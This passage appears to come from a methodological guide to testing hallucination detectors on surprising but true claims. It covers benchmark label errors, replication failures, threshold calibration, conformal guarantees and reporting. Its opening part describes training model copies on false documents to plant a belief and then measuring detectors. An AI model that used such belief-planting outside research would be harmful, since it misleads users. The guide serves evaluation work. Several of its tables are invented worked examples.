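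Among detectors that use the trained model, P(True) should flag the Kansas result once training has led the model to reject it. Semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it may flag the result only when the model's answers are split. The tester should therefore also run semantic entropy on copies trained on fewer documents, which may give split answers.

An evidence checker is worth testing if the trained model is the part that reads the passages. The tester can give the checker an official report of the Kansas vote and see whether it accepts the claim. If the untouched model and the copy trained on true documents both accept the claim but the copy trained on false documents rejects it, the false belief has outweighed the report.

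## Certifying that each claim is true

A false-positive rate means little unless the claims marked true are true. Surprising claims need stricter checks than expected ones because most statements that sound wrong are wrong. A tester who searches for surprising claims will find true ones mixed with myths, misprints and failed experiments.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 candidate claims through a checker that gives the right verdict on 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones, and keeps every claim that passes. The share of false claims among those kept depends on how many of the candidates were true.

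| Candidates | True claims kept | False claims kept | False share of kept claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 true, 500 false | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 true, 900 false | 95 | 45 | 32% |

The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second case has 900 false claims that it could pass and only 100 true ones.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. About 90 true claims and two false ones from the bottom row would then pass both checks, cutting the share of false claims from 32% to 2.4%. If both checkers rely on the same mistaken web page, the second check adds almost nothing.

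### Hard questions with wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Its makers kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, as Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*.

A model can "fail" a question because the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong and a model knows 90% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model will disagree with the official answer on 95 of the 950 that are correct and on nearly all of the 50 that are wrong. If the question writers keep only the questions the model fails, about a third of them (50 of 145) will have a wrong official answer.

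FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with one of its AI research agents and outside experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers. A later check by Scale AI, one of HLE's makers, put the error rate at 18%. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

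Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole exam for *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions as released and another 1,143 after repairs, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many repairs corrected notation or a faulty explanation, so not all of the 73% that didn't pass as released had wrong answers.

A tester who selects "true" claims that a model or a crowd rejects risks keeping claims that are mislabeled, as happened in the game *FoolMeTwice*.

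### How false claims distort the measured rate

Let e be the label error rate, the share of claims marked true that are in fact false. The detector flags the true claims at its false-positive rate and the mislabeled ones at its detection rate, so the test reports

measured rate = (1 − e) × false-positive rate + e × detection rate

Take 1,000 claims with e = 5%, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%.

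| Claims marked true | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really true | 950 | 19 |
| Really false | 50 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 64 (6.4%) |

The measured rate is more than three times the real one, and 45 of the 64 apparent false alarms are correct flags.

Label errors can also reverse a ranking. A detector with a 4% false-positive rate and a 40% detection rate is worse on both measures, but it would score 5.8% on this test and look slightly better.

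Label errors can even make surprise appear to affect a detector when it doesn't. If only 0.5% of the expected truths are mislabeled, the first detector's measured false-alarm rate is 2.4% on them and 6.4% on the surprising ones. A tester would conclude that surprise nearly triples the false alarms, although the detector treats both groups alike.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

false-positive rate = (measured rate − e × detection rate) / (1 − e)

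This recovers the 2% if e is exactly 5%. But if the tester estimates e at 3%, the corrected rate is 3.8%, and at 7% it is 0.1%. The detection rate is also uncertain. A checker has already accepted each mislabeled claim as true, so these claims are probably more convincing than the average matched falsehood. It is much better to keep e small. For this detector, e must be no more than about 1.1% to keep the measured rate within one percentage point of the real one.

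### Errors in published test sets

Well-known test sets have more errors than that. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3% for SimpleQA. If 3% of the claims labeled true were actually false, a detector that caught 90% of false claims and never flagged a true one would appear to have a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

The best-documented case of a faulty test set is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the full set was faulty, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers. In virology the figure was 57%. The official answer to one virology question is that the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send army teams to West Africa. Gema and colleagues suspect that many of the virology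 errors arose when someone converted the questions from a textbook's quizzes.

These errors changed the results considerably. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of checked virology questions but first on those without errors. The overall average does not show this, so a tester should estimate the error rate separately for each stratum and each source of claims.

#### Answers that go out of date

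An answer can be right when a test set is released and wrong a few years later. One set from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, although India now has more people. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web for the current answers in July 2025.

| | Questions examined | Answer can change | Outdated, among those | Outdated, among all |
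|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |

These figures are approximate and may be too high, because a wrong search result will usually make a good answer look outdated. Human reviewers judged 89.5% of 105 search answers to be accurate. Still, ageing is clearly a bigger problem for TruthfulQA, which is also the more tempting source of surprising claims, because it asks about laws, economies and other things that change.

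### How much evidence a claim needs

The right standard depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Type of claim | Minimum evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem or program output | A proof that a checker accepts, or a second run with the same output | The English sentence may not match what the proof or program establishes |
| Event, law, date or count | The official record and an independent second source | The facts may change, or reputable sources may give two accounts |
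| Scientific effect | The original experiment and a successful replication by another team | A larger study may later contradict both |
| Result of a single study | Not enough for a general claim | The effect may not exist |

The last row excludes many of the most appealing counterintuitive claims. The SCORE project tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper is counted once. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

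A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, since the new study may differ from the old one in an important way. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. But if even half of a test set's single-study claims were false, the detector in the example above would have a measured false-positive rate of 46%.

Surprising results may be less likely than average to replicate. An earlier project repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). The Psychologist reports that the more surprising results were less likely to replicate. Replication failures also occur in cancer biology, where fewer than half of 50 experiments held up when researchers repeated them.

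A single study can still support a claim about what happened in that study, like the earlier one about Israeli day-care centres. For such a claim to be true, the researchers need only have reported their data honestly and correctly. It may be less surprising than the general finding, because readers may easily believe that one experiment had an odd result.

#### A retraction after 15 years

In December 2010, *Science* published a paper on bacteria from California's Mono Lake that supposedly could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element in all known life. The claim would have looked like an ideal surprising truth because it contradicted basic chemistry but had appeared in a prestigious journal and been presented at a NASA press conference.

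Two papers in 2012 described failed attempts to replicate the finding, but *Science* did not retract the original until July 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) explains that the journal had not previously retracted papers for honest mistakes of this kind, but has since widened its criteria to include papers whose experiments don't support their main conclusions. The editors cited evidence of contamination. Most of the authors objected and stand by their data.

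A tester who checked only for retractions would have accepted this claim for 13 years after the failed replications. Retractions are still worth checking, and the check is easy to automate with the Retraction Watch database, which lists more than 60,000 and is now part of Crossref, a registry of scholarly papers. But the tester also has to search for replication attempts and published criticism, such as the eight technical comments on the arsenic paper that *Science* itself printed.

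Retraction removes support for a claim without proving it false, so the test set should label a retracted claim false only if separate evidence contradicts it. Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) calls the decision by *Science* to retract a controversial precedent. If other journals follow it, they could retract more old findings without any new experiment.

### Checking a claim step by step

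The following procedure works for most claims about the world:

1. Write the claim with its date and scope.
2. Find two independent sources and trace each to its origin.
3. Pay a reviewer to refute the claim.
4. Set a date for the next review.
5. Apply a removal rule chosen before any detector runs.

A claim with vague scope can be true under one reading and false under another. One HLE question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was "less than always", because chips introduce tiny rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which follows from the method's mathematics. A claim in a test set should specify whether it is about the algorithm itself or the algorithm running on a particular machine. Likewise,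 "California allows first cousins to marry" needs a year, because legislators could change the law.

Surprising facts spread by copying, so the tester should trace each claim to its sources. Dozens of web pages say that teaching at Oxford began before the Aztecs founded Tenochtitlan, but pages that repeat one another count as a single source. The tester should look up each date separately. The traditional date for Tenochtitlan comes from accounts written after the Spanish conquest and may not be exact, but the two dates are more than 200 years apart, so the claim would still be true if one were off by decades. Claims with a margin this wide are safer than those that depend on a single year.

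Checkers also have to read the source itself. Fan and colleagues point out that an automatic checker that reads only search-result snippets can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deeper in the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. They had two postgraduates extract about 120 claims from ten model-written answers to research questions and check them against the cited papers. This took around ten hours, and the postgraduates agreed only 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

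Paying someone to refute a claim gives that person a reason to keep looking after finding a page that agrees with it. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results* describes a similar scheme, in which the exam's makers offered outsiders a bounty for reporting serious errors. The bounty ended in March 2025, and FutureHouse's audit that summer still found many such errors. An open bounty covers only the questions that volunteers choose to examine, so it is better to assign every claim to a named reviewer with relevant expertise. The reviewer could get a fixed fee per claim and a bonus for each refutation that a third person accepts. Mixing in some known falsehoods shows how well the reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who misses two out of 20 will probably miss some real errors too.

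The removal rule should cover claims that nobody can settle. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain questions in a separate group and recorded why each was uncertain and what expertise might resolve it. A tester can do the same and leave such claims out of the main results. Removing one claim unbalances its quartet, so the tester should remove the other three too, then recompute every detector's results on the new version.

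### Rechecking flagged and unflagged claims alike

If a tester rechecks the "true" claims a detector flagged and removes those that turn out to be false, but doesn't recheck the unflagged claims, the measured false-positive rate will be too low.

Suppose a test has 1,000 claims marked true, and the detector's real false-positive rate is 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really true | 90 | 810 |
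| Really false | 60 | 40 |

The measured rate is 15% (150 of 1,000). A strict reviewer then rechecks the 150 flagged claims and rejects all 60 false ones, but also 18 of the 90 true ones because the evidence for them seems weak. That leaves 72 flagged claims out of 922, or 7.8%. A perfect reviewer would have produced 9.6%, so most of the bias comes from applying a strict standard to only one group.

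The remedy is to draw 150 unflagged claims at random and give them to the same reviewer. About 36 will fail, seven of them false and 29 true, so 76% pass. Applied to all 850 unflagged claims, that leaves about 646. The corrected rate is

72 / (72 + 646) = 10.0%

This is right even though the reviewer wrongly rejects a fifth of the true claims, because those mistakes now affect both groups equally. The two sets of 150 should be mixed, with no sign of which claims the detector flagged. With equal numbers, the reviewer can't assume that most of the claims are suspect.

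Rechecking only the claims that one detector flagged also gives that detector an unfair advantage. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. After a perfect reviewer removes the 60 false claims that the first detector flagged, the second will flag about 24 of the 40 false claims that remain. Its measured false positive rate will be 12.1%, against 9.6% for the first.

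#### What audits of other test sets found

Test builders often recheck only the questions that models get wrong. For its audit of Arabic benchmarks, *Jais 3* (2026) collected the questions that at least one of the strongest models had answered wrongly. This finds bad questions efficiently, but it misses those where every model agrees with a wrong official answer. In a test of surprising claims, these would include popular myths that the tester has mistakenly put among the expected truths.

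The results of such audits are also easy to misread. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. An automatic check found that the official answer was wrong in 23.8% of the flagged questions it examined and right in 65.4%. As the paper notes, 23.8% is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole.

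Estimating that rate requires checking both groups. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. At these rates, if a method flagged 5% of a test set, about 41% of the bad questions would be among those it didn't flag.

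Automatic methods of checking labels do worst when the labels are wrong in a consistent way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) checked a collection of scanned documents by training a model on the labels and then looking for labels the model rated as unlikely. Because the model had learned the mistakes in the labels, this method put the error rate at 2% to 6%, while human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of pages.

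*RealCompanion* (2026) handled this better. It used a model to audit its 1,533 items, then checked 119 unflagged ones by hand and found no wrong reference answers. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 2.5% here. To show at the same confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged claims are false, a tester would need to check about 300 and find no errors.

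### Labelling answers that a model wrote

Tests of sampling methods often use answers that a model wrote, and someone has to label each one as true or false. In October 2026, Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki measured how well automatic judges do this. Three small models each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. One person labelled all 900 answers. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3% (kappa 0.81).

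The judges saw each answer with its reference and applied one of two rules. The first rule was to mark anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination. The second was to mark an answer as a hallucination only if it conflicted with the reference or got a specific detail wrong. If the reference is "Coventry", the answer "Coventry, in the West Midlands" is a hallucination under the first rule but not the second.

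These percentages come from adding up the study's error counts for the three answering models.

| Judge | True answers marked as hallucinations: first rule | Second rule | Hallucinations missed: first rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

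Under the first rule, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the true answers. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected far fewer, apparently because it applied the rule less literally. The second rule reduced these errors for all four judges in the table, but they also missed more real hallucinations. Llama-3-8B accepted so many answers that its labels were nearly useless.

The second prompt was also longer and more detailed, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the rule and the length separately with GPT-5-mini. The model wrongly rejected 53% of true answers with the original first prompt and 11% with the original second prompt. It rejected 12% with a short prompt containing the second rule and 64% with a long prompt containing the first rule, so the difference came from the rule rather than the amount of instruction.

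These mistakes put true answers in the "false" group, so they mainly distort the detection rate. With GPT-5-mini's labels under the first rule, 40% of the answers marked as hallucinations would be true. A detector that catches 90% of actual hallucinations and flags 2% of true answers would seem to catch only 55% of hallucinations. The test set would also lose many of its surprising truths, because a short reference answer is unlikely to include an unexpected but correct detail.

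Human labels also contain errors. When two people disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. In this study that is about 5% overall and 7% on TruthfulQA. Two people should therefore label every answer, with a third to settle disagreements.

Asking the models for short answers would also help. With the second rule, the three best judges disagreed with the main human labeller on 4% to 5% of answers up to 32 tokens long, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

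## Setting thresholds and reporting false-positive rates

A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold, so the tester should fix the threshold before scoring any surprising claims:

1. Collect ordinary true claims, of the kind the detector will meet in use, and keep them out of the test set.
2. Score these calibration claims and set the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of them.
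3. Freeze the threshold, along with the model version, the prompt, the number of samples and any tools.
4. Run the detector on the true claims and matched falsehoods in every stratum of surprise, and count the flags.

Adjusting the threshold until a detector flags only 5% of the surprising truths would give any detector a low false-positive rate on them, even one that scored claims at random. The detector would miss more falsehoods at that threshold, and people who used it at its normal threshold would still get the false alarms.

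### Choosing the threshold

A round threshold such as 0.5 is a poor choice because many detectors' scores are not probabilities. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on answers from four small models. When the method that compares repeated answers gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, 39% to 69% of those answers were hallucinations.

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score is no safer, because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. Cherif tuned thresholds this way on TruthfulQA, where 93% of the small models' answers were hallucinations. The thresholds averaged an F1 of 0.85, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.96. On a set of school science questions where 2.5% of the answers were hallucinations, the same thresholds scored 0.06.

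*SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a fine-tuned detector tended to predict hallucinations about as often as they occurred in its training data, so it flagged too much on question sets where hallucinations were rare.

Conformal calibration avoids these problems by using only true claims. It compares each new claim's score with those of n calibration claims:

p = (1 + number of calibration claims that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

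The detector flags the new claim if p is at most 0.05. With 1,000 calibration claims, this means no more than 49 of them score at least as high as the new claim. The real false-positive rate depends on which calibration claims the tester happened to collect. It could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10% with 100 claims, but the range narrows to about 4% to 6% with 1,000.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tried this on phishing filters and also recommends at least 1,000 calibration examples. One filter asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was malicious, and the model gave only 11 different values. A threshold tuned in the usual way to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% of them in the test. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8% but also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%.

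Raising the target false-positive rate to 5% left the filter's actual rate at 0.8%, because the next threshold down would have flagged more than 5% of the calibration emails. An LLM judge that rates claims from 0 to 100 may have the same problem, so testers should report both the target and the actual rate. Averaging scores over several runs gives a finer scale. With GPT-4o, averaging three runs raised the detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

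### Two detectors with the same false alarms

Suppose a tester runs two detectors on 100 quartets, after setting each threshold on separate ordinary claims.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected truths flagged | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Surprising truths flagged | 38 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Expected falsehoods flagged | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Surprising falsehoods flagged | 97 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
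| AUROC, expected claims | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, surprising claims | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The AUROCs assume that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width.

The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 29% to 48% on surprising truths and 2% to 11% on expected truths. The difference is 33 points, with an interval of roughly 22 to 43, so both detectors clearly raise more false alarms on surprising truths.

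Detector A still separates true surprising claims from false ones well. It gives all surprising claims higher scores, true or false, but this doesn't change the AUROC within the stratum, which compares surprising claims only with each other. With a higher threshold for surprising claims, the detector could flag 5% of the true ones and still catch about 70% of the false ones.

Detector B has lost nearly all its ability to tell true from false among surprising claims. It flags 45% of the falsehoods and 38% of the truths, a gap of 7 points (interval −7 to 20). If the tester raised the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of surprising truths, it would catch only about 7% of surprising falsehoods.

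Both measures are needed, because detector A seems unaffected by how surprising a claim is if we look only at AUROC, and the two detectors seem identical if we look only at false-positive rates. Li and colleagues nevertheless use AUROC as the main measure in OpenHalDet.

An overall detection rate can also hide large differences between types of error. *The Detectability Gap* reports that one detector caught 66% of errors on TriviaQA, with rates of 58% for those the paper calls "ghost" hallucinations and 92% for those it calls "flickering".

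Label errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the example. By the earlier correction formula, if 5% of the surprising claims labeled true were false, detector A's false-positive rate would fall only from 38% to 35%. About 36 of the 100 claims would have to be false to bring the rate down to 5%.

### How many claims the test needs

The number of claims needed in each group depends on the difference the tester wants to detect. For two false-positive rates p₁ and p₂ with average m, the usual approximation is

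n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Expected truths flagged | Surprising truths flagged | Claims needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 38% | about 25 |

With 100 claims per group, a significance test would miss a real difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 15% about a third of the time. A tester who finds no significant difference should therefore report the confidence interval for the difference, since it may still include a gap large enough to matter.

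Paraphrases don't count as extra claims. Suppose the tester writes five versions of each of the 100 surprising truths and the detector flags 190 of the 500 sentences. Treating them as independent gives an interval of 34% to 42%, which is too narrow, because a detector that flags one version of a claim will usually flag the others. If the correlation between verdicts on the same claim is 0.8, the 500 sentences carry as much information as

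500 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 119

independent claims, and the interval is 30% to 47%.

Claims in the same quartet are also related. A bootstrap handles both problems. The tester draws 100 quartets at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the claims and paraphrases in each quartet together, and recomputes the rates. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

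### Comparing detectors on the same claims

Two detectors that judge the same claims need a paired test, which looks only at the claims on which they disagree. Suppose detector C flags 28 of the surprising truths, compared with detector A's 38:

| | C flags | C passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 25 | 13 |
| A passes | 3 | 59 |

The two detectors disagree on 16 claims, and detector A raises the false alarm on 13 of them. If the detectors were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as independent samples would give a probability of 13% and fail to detect the difference.

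Bista and colleagues' results show the same effect. With phishing at 2% of emails, two ways of setting the threshold produced 83 and 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails. Their separate intervals, 55 to 113 and 35 to 83, overlap widely. Comparing the two methods' verdicts on the same emails showed that the second produced between 10 and 43 fewer false alarms per 10,000.

Five detectors and four strata allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The tester should name the main comparison in advance.

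#### Using credence in a regression

The earlier regression estimated how the chance of a flag rises with surprisal among true claims. Adding the false claims also shows whether the detector gets worse at telling true from false:

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × s + c × F + d × s × F

Here q is the chance that the detector flags a claim, s is the claim's surprisal, and F is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. If b is positive, the detector flags true claims more often as their surprisal increases. If d is well below zero, the gap in flagging between false and true claims shrinks as surprisal increases.

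In the invented data, let s be 0 for expected claims and 1 for surprising ones. Then b is 2.45 for both detectors, so the odds of a false alarm are about 12 times as high for surprising claims as for expected ones. But d is 0.17 for detector A and −3.50 for detector B.

A real analysis should use the measured surprisals and compute confidence intervals by resampling whole quartets. It can include people's credence and the model's credence as separate terms. If flags vary with the model's credence but not with people's when both are included, the detector is probably relying on its model's credence. If the two credences are too closely correlated to separate their effects, both intervals will be wide.

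### Which remedies the results support

**Separate thresholds** could work for detector A but not for detector B. They also require a way to recognise surprising claims without knowing whether they are true. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' claims about energy systems, calibrates separately for six classes of claim, such as those about voltage. A claim's degree of surprise is not as easy to see as its class, because nobody will have surveyed the public about a new claim. The detector would have to use a model's credence instead, and it would apply the wrong threshold to any claim it put in the wrong group.

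A higher threshold also lets more falsehoods through. The invented benchmark in the first section had 20 surprising truths and 440 surprising falsehoods. On those claims, detector A would pass about 12 truths and 13 falsehoods at its original threshold, and 19 truths and 132 falsehoods at the higher one. The 7 extra truths may not justify the 119 extra falsehoods unless someone checks everything that passes.

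**Abstention** means the detector answers "unsure" for scores near the threshold. Bista and colleagues' email filter works similarly. It passes messages with p above 0.10, automatically blocks those at 0.005 or below, and leaves the rest for people to review. Abstention helps if most false alarms have scores only slightly above the threshold. But a detector could reach a false-positive rate of 0% by answering "unsure" to every surprising claim, so these answers need their own column, like refusals.

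A second check with evidence can clear true claims that the first detector flagged. Suppose an evidence checker clears 30 of detector A's 38 false alarms on surprising truths and wrongly clears four of the 97 falsehoods it caught. The combined system then has a false-positive rate of 8% and a detection rate of 93%. With detector B, the same checker would also leave about eight false alarms, but it would never receive the 55 of 100 surprising falsehoods that detector B failed to flag. Sending the checker every surprising claim, not just the flagged ones, would be better. Either way, the tester has to measure the checker's errors on surprising claims, because search can add false alarms, as it did with the short news videos.

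### What a guaranteed error rate covers

Conformal calibration guarantees that the chance of flagging a new true claim is at most the chosen rate, provided that any ordering of the new and calibration claims' scores is equally likely. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies this to hallucinations. The method calibrates several scores, including semantic entropy, on prompts that the model usually answers correctly, then combines them in a way that limits false alarms overall. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested it on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, so their results don't show how it performs on surprising truths.

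An overall limit of 5% allows a much higher rate in a small group. If 3% of true claims are surprising and the detector flags 38% of those, it can flag 4% of the others and still meet the limit:

0.03 × 38% + 0.97 × 4% ≈ 5%

Experiments on related guarantees found similar gaps between overall and group results. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) set thresholds so that sets of sampled answers to TriviaQA questions would contain a correct answer 80% of the time. A single threshold achieved 80.0% overall but only 65.1% in the worse of two groups of questions. A threshold that varied with a question's difficulty raised the worse group's rate to 76.3%. A simpler version without the formal guarantee did equally well in that group, so the improvement seems to come from varying the threshold.

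Ye and colleagues also note that no method can guarantee the false-positive rate for every individual question without further assumptions. A tester can guarantee it for each of a few named groups, but each group needs its own calibration claims. A 5% limit requires at least 19 claims per group, and a stable threshold requires many more. For surprising truths, someone would have to find and certify each of these claims, and the tester could not reuse them in the test.

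#### Guarantees about something else

Some published guarantees limit missed hallucinations instead of false alarms. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), for example, calibrates on hallucinated answers, which guarantees a detection rate but does not limit how many true answers the detector flags.

Other methods remove doubtful claims from an answer and guarantee how often all the remaining claims are true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) uses a single threshold to do this, and its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. In its experiments, the share of fully factual answers varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

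Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, tested the same approach on short biographies. With a target of 80%, all the remaining claims were true in 81% of answers overall, but in 74% of answers about people with few Wikipedia page views. The filter kept 2% of the claims. Their method, which sets a threshold for each group and combines scores from three models, kept 43% with the same overall success rate. But when they calibrated it on medical questions that were easier than the test questions, the success rate fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group.

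#### When the new claims are different

A guarantee also weakens when the mix of claims changes. If 3% of detector A's calibration claims are surprising but 40% of a research group's claims are, the detector would flag about 18% of the group's true claims (0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 5%). *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new example. This kept detection rates closer to their target as the mix of trivia and mathematics questions changed. It may help less with surprise, because two claims in a quartet can differ by one word and be almost identical on a similarity measure.

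Making a truth probe more cautious on unfamiliar material can cause it to reject many more correct answers. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on six sets of questions, tested them on a seventh, and tried to keep the share of wrong answers they accepted below 30%. Standard conformal calibration averaged 25%, but reached 47% or more in a fifth of the tests. A stricter version averaged 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers. It would therefore have a false-positive rate of 76% as a hallucination detector, compared with 44% for the standard version.

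### What to report

Here is a model results table for detector A, with two more invented strata.

| Stratum | True claims flagged (95% interval) | False claims flagged (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 5 of 100 (2–11%) | 70 of 100 (60–78%) | 0.94 |
| Obscure | 24 of 100 (17–33%) | 31 of 100 (23–41%) | 0.56 |
| Surprising, empirical | 38 of 100 (29–48%) | 97 of 100 (92–99%) | 0.94 |
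| Surprising, mathematics and code | 12 of 100 (7–20%) | 90 of 100 (83–94%) | 0.96 |

The table gives no average across strata, since that would depend on the mix of claims. The text around it should state:

- **The detector:** the model version, full prompt, number of samples, tools and date of the run.
- **The threshold:** its value, the target rate, and the number and source of the calibration claims.
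- **The surprise ratings:** whose expectations they measure, when the tester collected them, and where the boundaries between strata are.
- **The labels:** the estimated label error rate in each stratum, and the false-positive rates after correcting for it.
- **The unit:** whether each count refers to a claim, a paraphrase or a whole answer. At 5% per claim, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.
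- **Missing verdicts:** how many true and false claims in each stratum got a refusal or an "unsure".
- **Changes of plan:** anything the tester decided after seeing the results, including which claims to remove.

The report should identify which claims are public, because future models may train on them, as current ones probably did on TruthfulQA. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests for language models, keeps some of its prompts private and has Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, run every evaluation.

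A tester can do the same by keeping a random half of the quartets private, without splitting any quartet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages its public and private results, but reporting them separately is better for this purpose. If a detector flags 6 of 50 surprising truths in the public half and 18 of 50 in the private half, training on the public claims is a likely explanation. Private claims can also leak during a test, because a commercial model's provider receives every claim sent to the model and a search engine receives the queries. The tester should therefore reserve a few quartets that have never been sent to an outside service, and use them only when a result looks too good.
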